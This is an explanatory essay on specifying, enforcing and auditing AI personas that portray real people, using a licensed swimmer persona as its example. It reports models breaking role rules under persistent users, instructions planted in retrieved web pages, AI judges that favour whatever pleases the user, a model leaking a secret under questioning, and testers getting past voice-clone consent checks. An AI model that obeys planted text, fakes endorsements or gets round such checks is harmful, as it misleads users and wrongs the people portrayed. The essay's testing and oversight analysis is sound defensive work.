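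Models follow some kinds of rules better than others. They kept to limits on topics and attitudes 93.8 per cent of the time, which is encouraging for the swimmer's ban on politics, but followed rules about reporting information accurately and completely 84.5 per cent of the time. When a rule required details that the user wanted left out, compliance fell to 68.7 per cent. An operator should therefore worry more about whether the persona faithfully reports what the swimmer wrote than about whether it avoids politics.

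Those were single requests. Ghate and colleagues instead simulated conversations of up to eight turns with plausible users who wanted something the role didn't allow, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. Qwen3-32B clearly breached the tutor's academic integrity rule in 83.6 per cent of conversations. Their software searched for situations that cause failures, so ordinary students would see fewer breaches. But the swimmer's persona is likely to have the same problem, because models learn in training to be helpful, and a fan who begs for her opinion is asking for help that the specification forbids.

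Models can also break the same specification in opposite ways. Ghate and colleagues told models to play a menacing game character who stays in role but respects a player's signals of distress. Two open-weight models clearly failed to respect those signals in 58 and 62 per cent of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly broke character in 73 per cent. An instruction that stops one model from carrying on too long could make another stop too soon, so an operator that switches models can't assume the specification will work equally well.

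Long rankings of rules are much harder to follow. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with conflicting instructions at up to 12 levels of priority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks, though one mistake was enough to fail a task. But accuracy also generally fell as levels were added, even though the number of instructions to satisfy stayed the same. This is why the swimmer's specification has four levels. If her lawyer and the operator can settle a conflict beforehand, they should write down the answer instead of adding a fifth level.

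### What each means of enforcement can do

**Written instructions** are the easiest method, and the operator can change them in minutes. Firm wording helps. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened a bare rule by closing off obvious workarounds and telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance with the rule under direct challenge rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. "Don't recommend products in her voice, in any language or format, whatever reason the user gives" is therefore better than "Avoid endorsements."

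Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0 per cent. To pass, a model then had to both follow the rule and give the scripted refusal, so the drop doesn't show that more models broke the rule. Still, a fixed sentence gives the model another thing to get wrong, and users would soon tire of it. No wording guarantees that a model will follow a rule, and written instructions can become less effective in long conversations.

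**Retrieval from the approved record** gives the model the swimmer's actual words. This makes a faithful answer easier and lets the app show the user which book it came from. It can't supply a view she never expressed or stop the model from inventing one. Leaving something out of the record also doesn't remove it from the model, which may well have learned about her ban, for example, from newspapers during training.

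Retrieved text can also contain planted instructions. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models resisted instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material 69.6 per cent of the time on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them. Two books and a manual are fairly safe, but if the app also searches the web for news about the swimmer, a goggles company could hide a recommendation on a page it expects the app to retrieve.

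**Further training** builds habits into the model, so they depend less on the prompt. *AI YOU Town* cites work in which training over whole conversations cut a persona's inconsistencies by more than 55 per cent, but the builders would have to repeat this expensive training for each persona. Training is also a poor way to set the swimmer's particular limits, because she may change her mind and her licence will eventually expire. It suits general habits that would protect every portrayed person, such as not inventing opinions for real people, and the developer is best placed to teach them.

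**Filters on outputs** check each reply before the voice clone speaks it. A list of banned words would have missed the *Fortnite* Darth Vader's remark about Spanish. Another AI model can judge a reply's meaning, but it may share the first model's weakness. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had AI judges compare answers when the operator's and user's instructions conflicted. Most did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer the answer that pleased the user.

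A narrower question seems to work better. McCauley and colleagues gave their AI judge a detailed rubric for each kind of rule, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched human ones on all 300 responses they checked. A filter for the swimmer should therefore check whether a reply recommends a product, rather than whether the reply is good. The filter also has to finish before the user hears anything, which adds a pause to a spoken conversation.

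If a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of difficult conversations and a filter misses a tenth of those breaches, a breach gets through in only 0.2 per cent of those conversations. That estimate is optimistic if the same ambiguous sentences tend to cause errors in both the model and the filter.

**Human approval** gives the swimmer the most control, but only over answers that can wait. The operator could have her approve a fixed answer about the ban. If someone asks to use her voice in a charity video, the app could promise a reply by the next day and send a draft to her agent for approval. She or her agent can still misread a draft or approve drafts too quickly.

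### Steering the model from inside

Researchers have also tried to control a persona without written instructions. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers are associated with traits such as extraversion. Software can measure how strongly a pattern is present. It can also strengthen the pattern to push the model towards the trait, which researchers call steering.

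So far, steering is a weak way to enforce a specification. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), it changed a model's answers to personality questions, but the effect vanished once the prompt described a character, as a persona's prompt always does. Steering one trait may also change others. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that the patterns for five standard personality traits overlap, so making the swimmer's persona more outgoing might also make it less careful.

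Strong steering can damage the writing too. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that amplifying a trait made a model's text less coherent but barely changed its score on a standard knowledge test, so an operator relying on such tests could miss the damage. *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits that conflicted with a model's safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to bring out even with strong steering. If this is also true of cruelty, it would benefit the people portrayed.

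Measuring a model's internal activity looks more promising as a warning. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied a small Llama model that usually obeyed the user over the operator, and found that its internal activity showed which instruction it would follow. Steering along the right pattern raised its obedience to the operator from 13 to 53 per cent. The study covered only four conflicts, all about matters like formatting and style. But an app might one day use a similar signal to decide when to check a reply before speaking it, although the signal wouldn't show whether the swimmer holds an opinion.

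### The limits people wrote on Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora let people write limits for their own likenesses. A user recorded their face and voice to make a "character", originally called a cameo, that could appear in AI-generated videos. *Characters*, OpenAI's page about the feature, describes four settings for who could use a character: only the user, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone.

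People could also add instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's examples were "never in violent or political content" and "always with a felt hat". A separate Strict mode limited embarrassing scenarios and major changes to a person's appearance, without requiring that person to list what they disliked. It also kept traits such as religion and gender presentation broadly consistent.

According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could withdraw access to the character at any time. This gave them much more control than most people have over a chatbot that portrays them. The company also checked prompts, video frames and speech transcripts, and human reviewers examined some of the most serious cases.

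OpenAI added the written limits only after Sora launched. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reported that people could at first choose who used their likeness but had almost no say in what those users did with it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on how often Sora obeyed the limits, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his likeness, and the absurd videos people made of him had more than a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg. Paul seemed delighted. The journalist Katie Notopoulos also let anyone use her likeness, and a stranger made a video of her looking pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of pregnant women, and she recognised it as fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, doubted that any classifier could protect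 people from this, given how many fetishes there are.

Notopoulos could have banned depictions of pregnancy, but hardly anyone would think to. The video may also have looked innocent by itself, because the evidence was in the stranger's other videos. A system that checks one request at a time would miss that evidence, however well she had written her limits. Allowing only people she knew to use her likeness would have protected her better.

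Sora closed in April 2026, so these settings are no longer in use there. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used, so the closure is little evidence of whether the limits worked. The Information reported that OpenAI had dropped the underlying model as well as the app.

One of its best protections, showing people drafts that use their likeness, would be hard to copy for a conversational persona. It is fair to show Notopoulos a draft video of herself, but showing the swimmer a private conversation about a user's divorce would violate the user's privacy.

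### Consent that software can read

Sora's settings worked only on Sora, but a public registry could tell any operator whether someone permits AI to use their identity. On 12 May 2026 the nonprofit RSL Media, whose founders include the actor Cate Blanchett, launched the Human Consent Standard for this purpose. It covers people's creative works, identities, voices, likenesses, characters and trademarks, according to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026).

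The nonprofit has since renamed itself. Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* lists three choices that software can read: allowed, allowed with terms, and prohibited. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reported that Blanchett opened a free registry at the European Parliament in June. The registry accepts people in the United States and the European Union, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*.

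*Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* explains that the terms apply to a person as a whole, not to individual files. This suits personas because a stranger can clone the swimmer's voice from a recording she has forgotten about, which a notice attached to her official videos wouldn't cover.

An operator can still ignore a registry, or describe the swimmer without naming her. A registry also doesn't settle the conflict if an actor prohibits AI versions of herself but a studio allows AI versions of her best-known character. And there may be several registries to consult. In July 2026 Authentic Interactions (2026) announced another open standard, the Digital Likeness Directive. An operator that finds no entry in one registry shouldn't take that as permission.

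A model also can't tell whether a claimed licence is real, which is the problem signed credentials address. The rights holder signs the licence file with a secret key. The operator's software then uses the matching public key to confirm that the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Someone first has to verify the swimmer's identity and confirm that the key belongs to her. The software also has to check regularly that she hasn't withdrawn the licence.

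Sora attached signed data to its videos under an industry standard called C2PA. The signature showed where a video came from, but it didn't prove that the people in it had agreed to appear.

A developer could require a signed licence from any operator that advertises a persona as authorised. It shouldn't require one for every use of a real name, because satirists and history teachers often have no licence and don't need one.

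The licence file could contain many of the same fields as the persona specification. Ordinary software can act on an expiry date, a country or a minimum age without using the model, but it would have to send the model the swimmer's rules to determine whether "Come and help us save the pool" is encouragement or politics.

### Detailed rules or a statement of purpose?

The operator could replace most of the specification with one sentence: "Help adults enjoy swimming and get better at it, and never leave anyone believing that the swimmer said, felt or endorsed something she didn't." A model applying this sentence would handle many requests nobody had foreseen. Suppose a user wants a birthday message for his wife in the swimmer's voice. The specification permits encouragement and doesn't exclude birthdays, but his wife would probably think the swimmer had recorded the message for her. The second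 half of the sentence therefore rules it out unless the message makes clear that it comes from an AI.

Detailed rules can cause trouble by seeming complete. A model given a list of forbidden subjects may conclude that everything else is fine, and users will look for the gaps. OpenAI seems to have recognised something similar with Strict mode, which spared people from having to imagine every embarrassing video. *IH-Benchmark* offers some evidence that models can apply a rule beyond its exact wording. Models followed the rules 83.1 per cent of the time when a user's request conflicted with them only indirectly, compared with 85.8 per cent when it challenged them openly.

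But a purpose leaves a lot to the model's judgement, which a persuasive user can influence. If someone asks whether a caffeine tablet would help him in Saturday's race, the purpose of helping him "get better at it" favours answering yes. The rule against medical advice keeps the persona from recommending a stimulant in the voice of a woman who served a ban for one. A rule is also easier to enforce against the operator, because the swimmer can more easily prove that the persona named a brand of goggles than that it failed to respect the spirit of her career.

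The specification should therefore begin with the purpose and add rules where a single mistake could do serious harm or where following the purpose would lead to the wrong answer. If no rule covers a request, the model should follow the purpose. The model can also use the purpose to be more careful than the rules require, but not to justify breaking a rule. Only the protections for users, which rank above all the rules, can justify that.

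## How can anyone check that a persona keeps to its limits?

A persona can have a clear specification and still misbehave, and the retired swimmer won't learn much about hers by chatting with it for an evening. She needs evidence about whether the consent behind a persona is real, whether the persona passes proper tests before release, and whether it behaves well with actual users. Success on one of these proves little about the others. For example, a stranger's illegal clone of her voice might pass every test of good conduct, and a licensed persona might break its limits on its first day by recommending a brand of goggles.

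### Did the person really agree?

The best-known test of consent checks is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published in March 2025. It covered Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, which all offered voice cloning free or cheaply. For each service, the researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio.

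Consumer Reports easily cloned voices with four of the six products it tested. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, says that these four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only made users tick a box or give a similar assurance that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made users speak a particular phrase first. This was better but not secure, because Consumer Reports found Descript's recorded consent statement easy to bypass, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning software lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

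A test of six services with one employee's voice can't show how often strangers clone people's voices without permission, but it doesn't take a large sample to see that a tick-box won't stop a dishonest user. Lovo, which Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued, at least had a form for the voice owner's contact details, but Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found in 2024 that filling it in was optional.

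Consumer Reports doesn't seem to have repeated its assessment, but another group has since retested one of the six. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students at UCLA helped test Speechify, which by then asked users to read a script aloud. The testers played a recording that didn't match the script, and Speechify accepted it. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat a 2024 robocall that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. These are allegations, which the Federation filed with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in July 2026, but a regulator could easily repeat the test.

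A stronger check compares voices. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish speech system, describes one for "professional" clones, in which a person reads aloud live and software checks that their voice matches the recordings. For "instant" clones, the developers admit that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse. An impersonator will choose an instant clone if it sounds good enough.

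Even a perfect voice match shows only that the right person read the script. Lehrman and Sage would probably have passed this check, because they willingly read whatever their Fiverr clients sent them. The script should state the purpose, so that nobody could record it thinking it was a test script for a radio advertisement. For example: "I agree that this company may clone my voice for a swimming coach that makes up its own replies."

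A live reading is no use for a dead performer, or for a persona that borrows only a name. In those cases the operator has to check the licence and confirm it directly with the rights holder, using contact details that didn't come from whoever supplied the licence.

### Building tests from the specification

To test the persona's conduct, the operator can write requests for each rule in the specification, some that the rule allows and some that it forbids. The swimmer's test set needs at least four kinds of material.

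| Kind of test | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | "How do I breathe on both sides?" | The persona explains it as her manual does. |
| Borderline requests | "Would you sign our petition to heat the lido?" | The persona doesn't sign or support it in her name. The assistant can help with the wording. |
| Long conversations | Sixty messages about training and a bad week at work, then "You'd never have quit, would you?" | The persona encourages the user without inventing a memory or a belief. |
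| Legitimate requests that it shouldn't refuse | "Be rude about my butterfly." | The persona teases him about his stroke and leaves his body alone. |

The test should include requests the persona ought to answer, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The operator should also write pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as "What do you eat before a race?" and "What do you take before a race?" The athlete's books probably answer the first, but the second could lead the persona to discuss her doping ban.

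The swimmer or her agent should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the persona's replies, because a fluent answer can persuade people that it is acceptable. The operator should hide some of the tests from the staff who write the prompt, who might otherwise tune it to those questions. The operator also needs to run each test several times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

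A developer's published scores for the underlying model can't replace these tests, because a role can make the model worse at following instructions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role, such as cardiologist. They added simple instructions that software could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. With the role, strict compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. For example, one model was asked to write a search pattern without using commas, and it gave only the pattern when it had no role, but as an "analyst" it added a helpful explanation that contained many commas.

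The swimmer's persona may not show the same drop, because a comma matters less than a false endorsement and these roles didn't portray real people. The paired design is still worth copying, because if the ordinary assistant passes a test and the persona fails it, the operator knows to look for the fault in the persona's instructions.

Long conversations need their own tests because personas can drift. *Persona-Pruner* (2026) found that its comparison models tended to become less consistent over ten turns, and a coaching app's users might talk to it for months. A second AI usually plays the user in these tests, and the choice of that AI can change the result. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) paired three speech models with one another in 7,560 one-minute conversations. One model, PersonaPlex, stayed in its role 51 per cent of the time with a cooperative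 partner and 29 per cent with one that kept changing the subject. Another, Raon, did better with the distracting partner. An operator should therefore test a persona with several simulated users and some real people.

Testers also have to listen to the audio, because a transcript doesn't show whether the voice said the same thing. In about 5 per cent of sessions, Raon's text was a coherent conversation while its voice spoke fluent-sounding nonsense about something else. A voice clone that reads out a language model's text works differently and may not have this fault.

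### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

If the persona passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. This is because a persona with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. When there are no failures, statisticians estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of tests.

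A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in ten million replies. The real number could be much lower, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To rule out more than ten, the operator would need to run three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent for this bound to hold. If the operator wrote 30 questions and reworded each 100 times, the result might be little better than 30 tests, which would give an upper bound of about 10 per cent. The bound for a particular rule depends only on the tests of that rule. If 300 of the 3,000 tests concerned politics, the operator can claim no upper bound lower than 1 per cent for political requests.

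Even these figures are optimistic, because determined users don't pick requests at random. Someone who wants the swimmer's voice to say something disgraceful will look for the weakest point and keep trying. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts, a user who tries it 700 times has about an even chance of success. If a thousand users try it once each, there is a 63 per cent chance that it works for at least one of them. That user can then post the clip and the wording for others to refine. Players got *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader to swear within hours of the character's release.

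The results also depend on who is attacking. When Kim and colleagues told one speech model to keep a secret, such as which holiday cottage a guest was staying in, it revealed the secret in 39 to 63 per cent of conversations, depending on which model they used to question it. The operator should therefore pay skilled people to try to make the persona break its limits, and report what they tried and how long it took. A report that five testers each spent a week seeking an endorsement, and that two got one, would be more useful to the swimmer than a very precise failure rate.

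### Can an AI mark the answers?

At a minute each, a person would need 50 hours to mark 3,000 replies, so most operators will have an AI model do it. In 2025 there was good reason to doubt such judges. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models short exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos and asked them to identify one of the speakers from a list. The best model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for people. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept only difficult exchanges, and the models they tested are now old.

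More recent results are better. Kim and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5's judgments of whether a speech model had stayed in its role with those of five human experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared an AI judge's decisions with people's on whether chatbot replies broke particular rules, and *From Facts to Insights* (2026) compared AI and human scores for role-playing agents.

| Study | Agreement between AI and people | Agreement among people |
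|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 89.3% with the experts' majority view | 77–88% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *From Facts to Insights* | Correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 | Correlation of 0.88 |

The AI judges did about as well as another person would have, though Kim and colleagues' comparison slightly favours the AI because a majority view is usually easier to match than one expert's. An older check in *Persistent Personas?* was less encouraging. The AI judge agreed with the only human judge, one of the paper's authors, 72 per cent of the time on how well models followed instructions specific to their roles. That is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

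How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on what it is judging. When Ji and colleagues had three people mark 100 pairs of answers, the AI judge's scores for how well a model embodied its persona correlated with theirs at 0.87 to 0.91. For whether an answer contained unsupported specifics, such as invented citations, the correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. So the AI judge was good at recognising a convincing performance, which the operator wants, and weaker at detecting inventions, which could hurt the swimmer. Results also varied between AI judges. Two scored answers as slightly more accurate when the model used a persona, while two others scored them as less accurate.

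The task was difficult partly because neither the people nor the AI looked anything up. For the swimmer's persona, the operator can give the judge her approved record and ask it to find the passage that supports each statement about her. If it can't find one, a person should check. This is much easier than deciding whether a reply "sounds like her". Narrow questions have worked well before, for example in McCauley and colleagues' tests of written limits.

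Human markers are limited too, because most have never met the swimmer. She should mark a sample of perhaps 200 replies herself, including some that the AI judge passed. If the judge misses one failure in ten at random, the upper bound on the failure rate from 3,000 clean tests rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. But if it always misses invented memories, no number of tests can show how often they occur.

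### Watching the persona in use

After release, a filter can check replies that no tester thought of. Suppose 0.1 per cent of replies break a rule, and the filter catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In ten million replies, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies that break a rule | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable replies | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

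Of the 108,900 flags, only 9,000, or about one in twelve, are real violations. Most are false alarms because acceptable replies are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber the violations, not because the filter is especially bad. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need about 900 hours to review them all. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make nearly half of the flags correct, so an operator may gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching a few more violations.

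The operator's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A false alarm does the user little harm if the app just switches to the ordinary assistant before he hears anything. But if the app bans users for trying to abuse the persona, far too many of those bans will be mistaken unless a person checks first.

The 1,000 missed violations are hard to find because they are spread among nearly ten million unflagged replies. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. A better method is to send testers into the live app as ordinary customers, as restaurant chains do with mystery diners. The testers can make requests that often cause violations and count how many of the resulting violations the filter catches. This doesn't require anyone to read real users' conversations.

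### Who should do the checking?

The operator keeps whatever logs exist, so it has most of the evidence. Binker Cosen observes that control over how a replica operates increasingly rests with the platform that hosts it. The operator also has a reason to prefer good results, so someone else needs to examine the evidence.

The swimmer knows her own views best and would spot an invented memory at once. But she can't read ten million replies, and users' conversations should stay private from her. She should grade test replies and rule on doubtful statements after the operator has removed the user's details.

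A union can do more checking than a performer can alone. It can hire specialists, compare operators, and press a company that would ignore one performer. But it also represents other members, who may want the persona to fail because it takes their work, and it doesn't help people outside the union, such as most of the academics in Grammarly's Expert Review.

An outside firm can bring technical skill and promise confidentiality, but it may be lenient if it depends on the operator for its next contract. The operator should pay, since it profits from the persona, but the swimmer or her union should choose the firm. Both sides should receive the findings at the same time, so that the operator can't edit them before the other side sees them.

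People without special access can also help. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America used only ordinary accounts to show how weak some consent checks were. Brookman told the senators that Consumer Reports wants to change laws that often impede good-faith testing. Operators could help now by promising not to sue or ban researchers who test their personas responsibly.

An auditor with access needs the licence and every version of the specification, with dates. The auditor also needs the dates of changes to the language model or voice clone, the tests and their results, the filter's counts, the complaints, and a list of the business customers who used the voice. A clause that lets the swimmer inspect these records is of little use if the operator never kept them. The operator can supply nearly all of them without revealing anything about a user.

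Conversations are harder to check because auditing them can expose users' private information. An auditor often needs to see what the user said, since "Yes, absolutely" could be an endorsement of a politician or of a stretching routine. Removing names may not protect the user if he has mentioned his swimming club, his job and his recent operation. But misconduct is impossible to investigate if no conversations are kept, and Epic didn't store those with *Fortnite*'s Vader. The Consumer Federation of America cites Speechify's privacy policy as a sign of missing oversight because it says employees don't monitor users' content, though many users would see that as a reason to choose the app.

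A sensible compromise is for the operator to delete most conversations quickly and keep only short excerpts containing confirmed violations or replies that users report. The auditor would read these excerpts on the operator's systems without taking copies. The swimmer would receive the persona's words and a one-line description of the question. The app should explain this before the first conversation, in a sentence people will read. For a griefbot or a therapist's persona, even excerpts may be too intrusive, so the auditor should rely on mystery customers unless a user chooses to share something.

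### A minimum report to the portrayed person

The swimmer should get a short report every three months, without having to ask. It should contain at least:

- how many conversations and replies there were, and which products and countries they came from;
- any change to the language model, voice clone or specification, with the results of new tests;
- the number of tests of each kind, the failures, and who marked them;
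- the filter's flags, how many were real, and its results against mystery customers;
- the exact words of each confirmed violation, without the user's details, and what the operator did about it;
- the subjects that users most often raised and her approved record didn't cover.

The last item would help both sides. If hundreds of users have asked what she thinks of wild swimming, she can write a paragraph about it, and the persona can then answer with her actual view.

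Serious violations can't wait three months. European data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell the regulator about a data breach, and a false statement in someone's voice can spread faster than that. These limits would be demanding but practical:

| What has happened | What the operator must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, a political or commercial endorsement, or dangerous advice in her voice | Switch off the voice for that kind of request, or altogether if it can't isolate the fault, and tell her agent | 24 hours after discovery |
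| A user may act on dangerous advice | Send a correction to everyone known to have heard it | 24 hours after discovery |
| A less serious invented opinion or memory | Fix the cause, add a test for it and correct any public copy the operator controls | 7 days |
| She and the operator disagree about a reply | Keep the persona off that subject while an independent expert decides | 30 days |
| The operator misses a deadline or a quarterly report | Let her suspend the licence without repaying any of her fee | 14 days after a written warning |

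A small operator could reasonably send a simpler report, but the time limits for serious violations should stay the same, because a clip from a small app can spread as far as one from a large app.

The licence should also require the operator to compensate for any real harm, and to pay a large additional sum if it hid a violation or failed to run the tests it promised. It should not set a fixed payment for every violation found, because that would give the operator a good reason to stop looking. Under these terms, an operator that found 40 invented opinions and fixed them within a week would owe less than one that found none because it hadn't checked.
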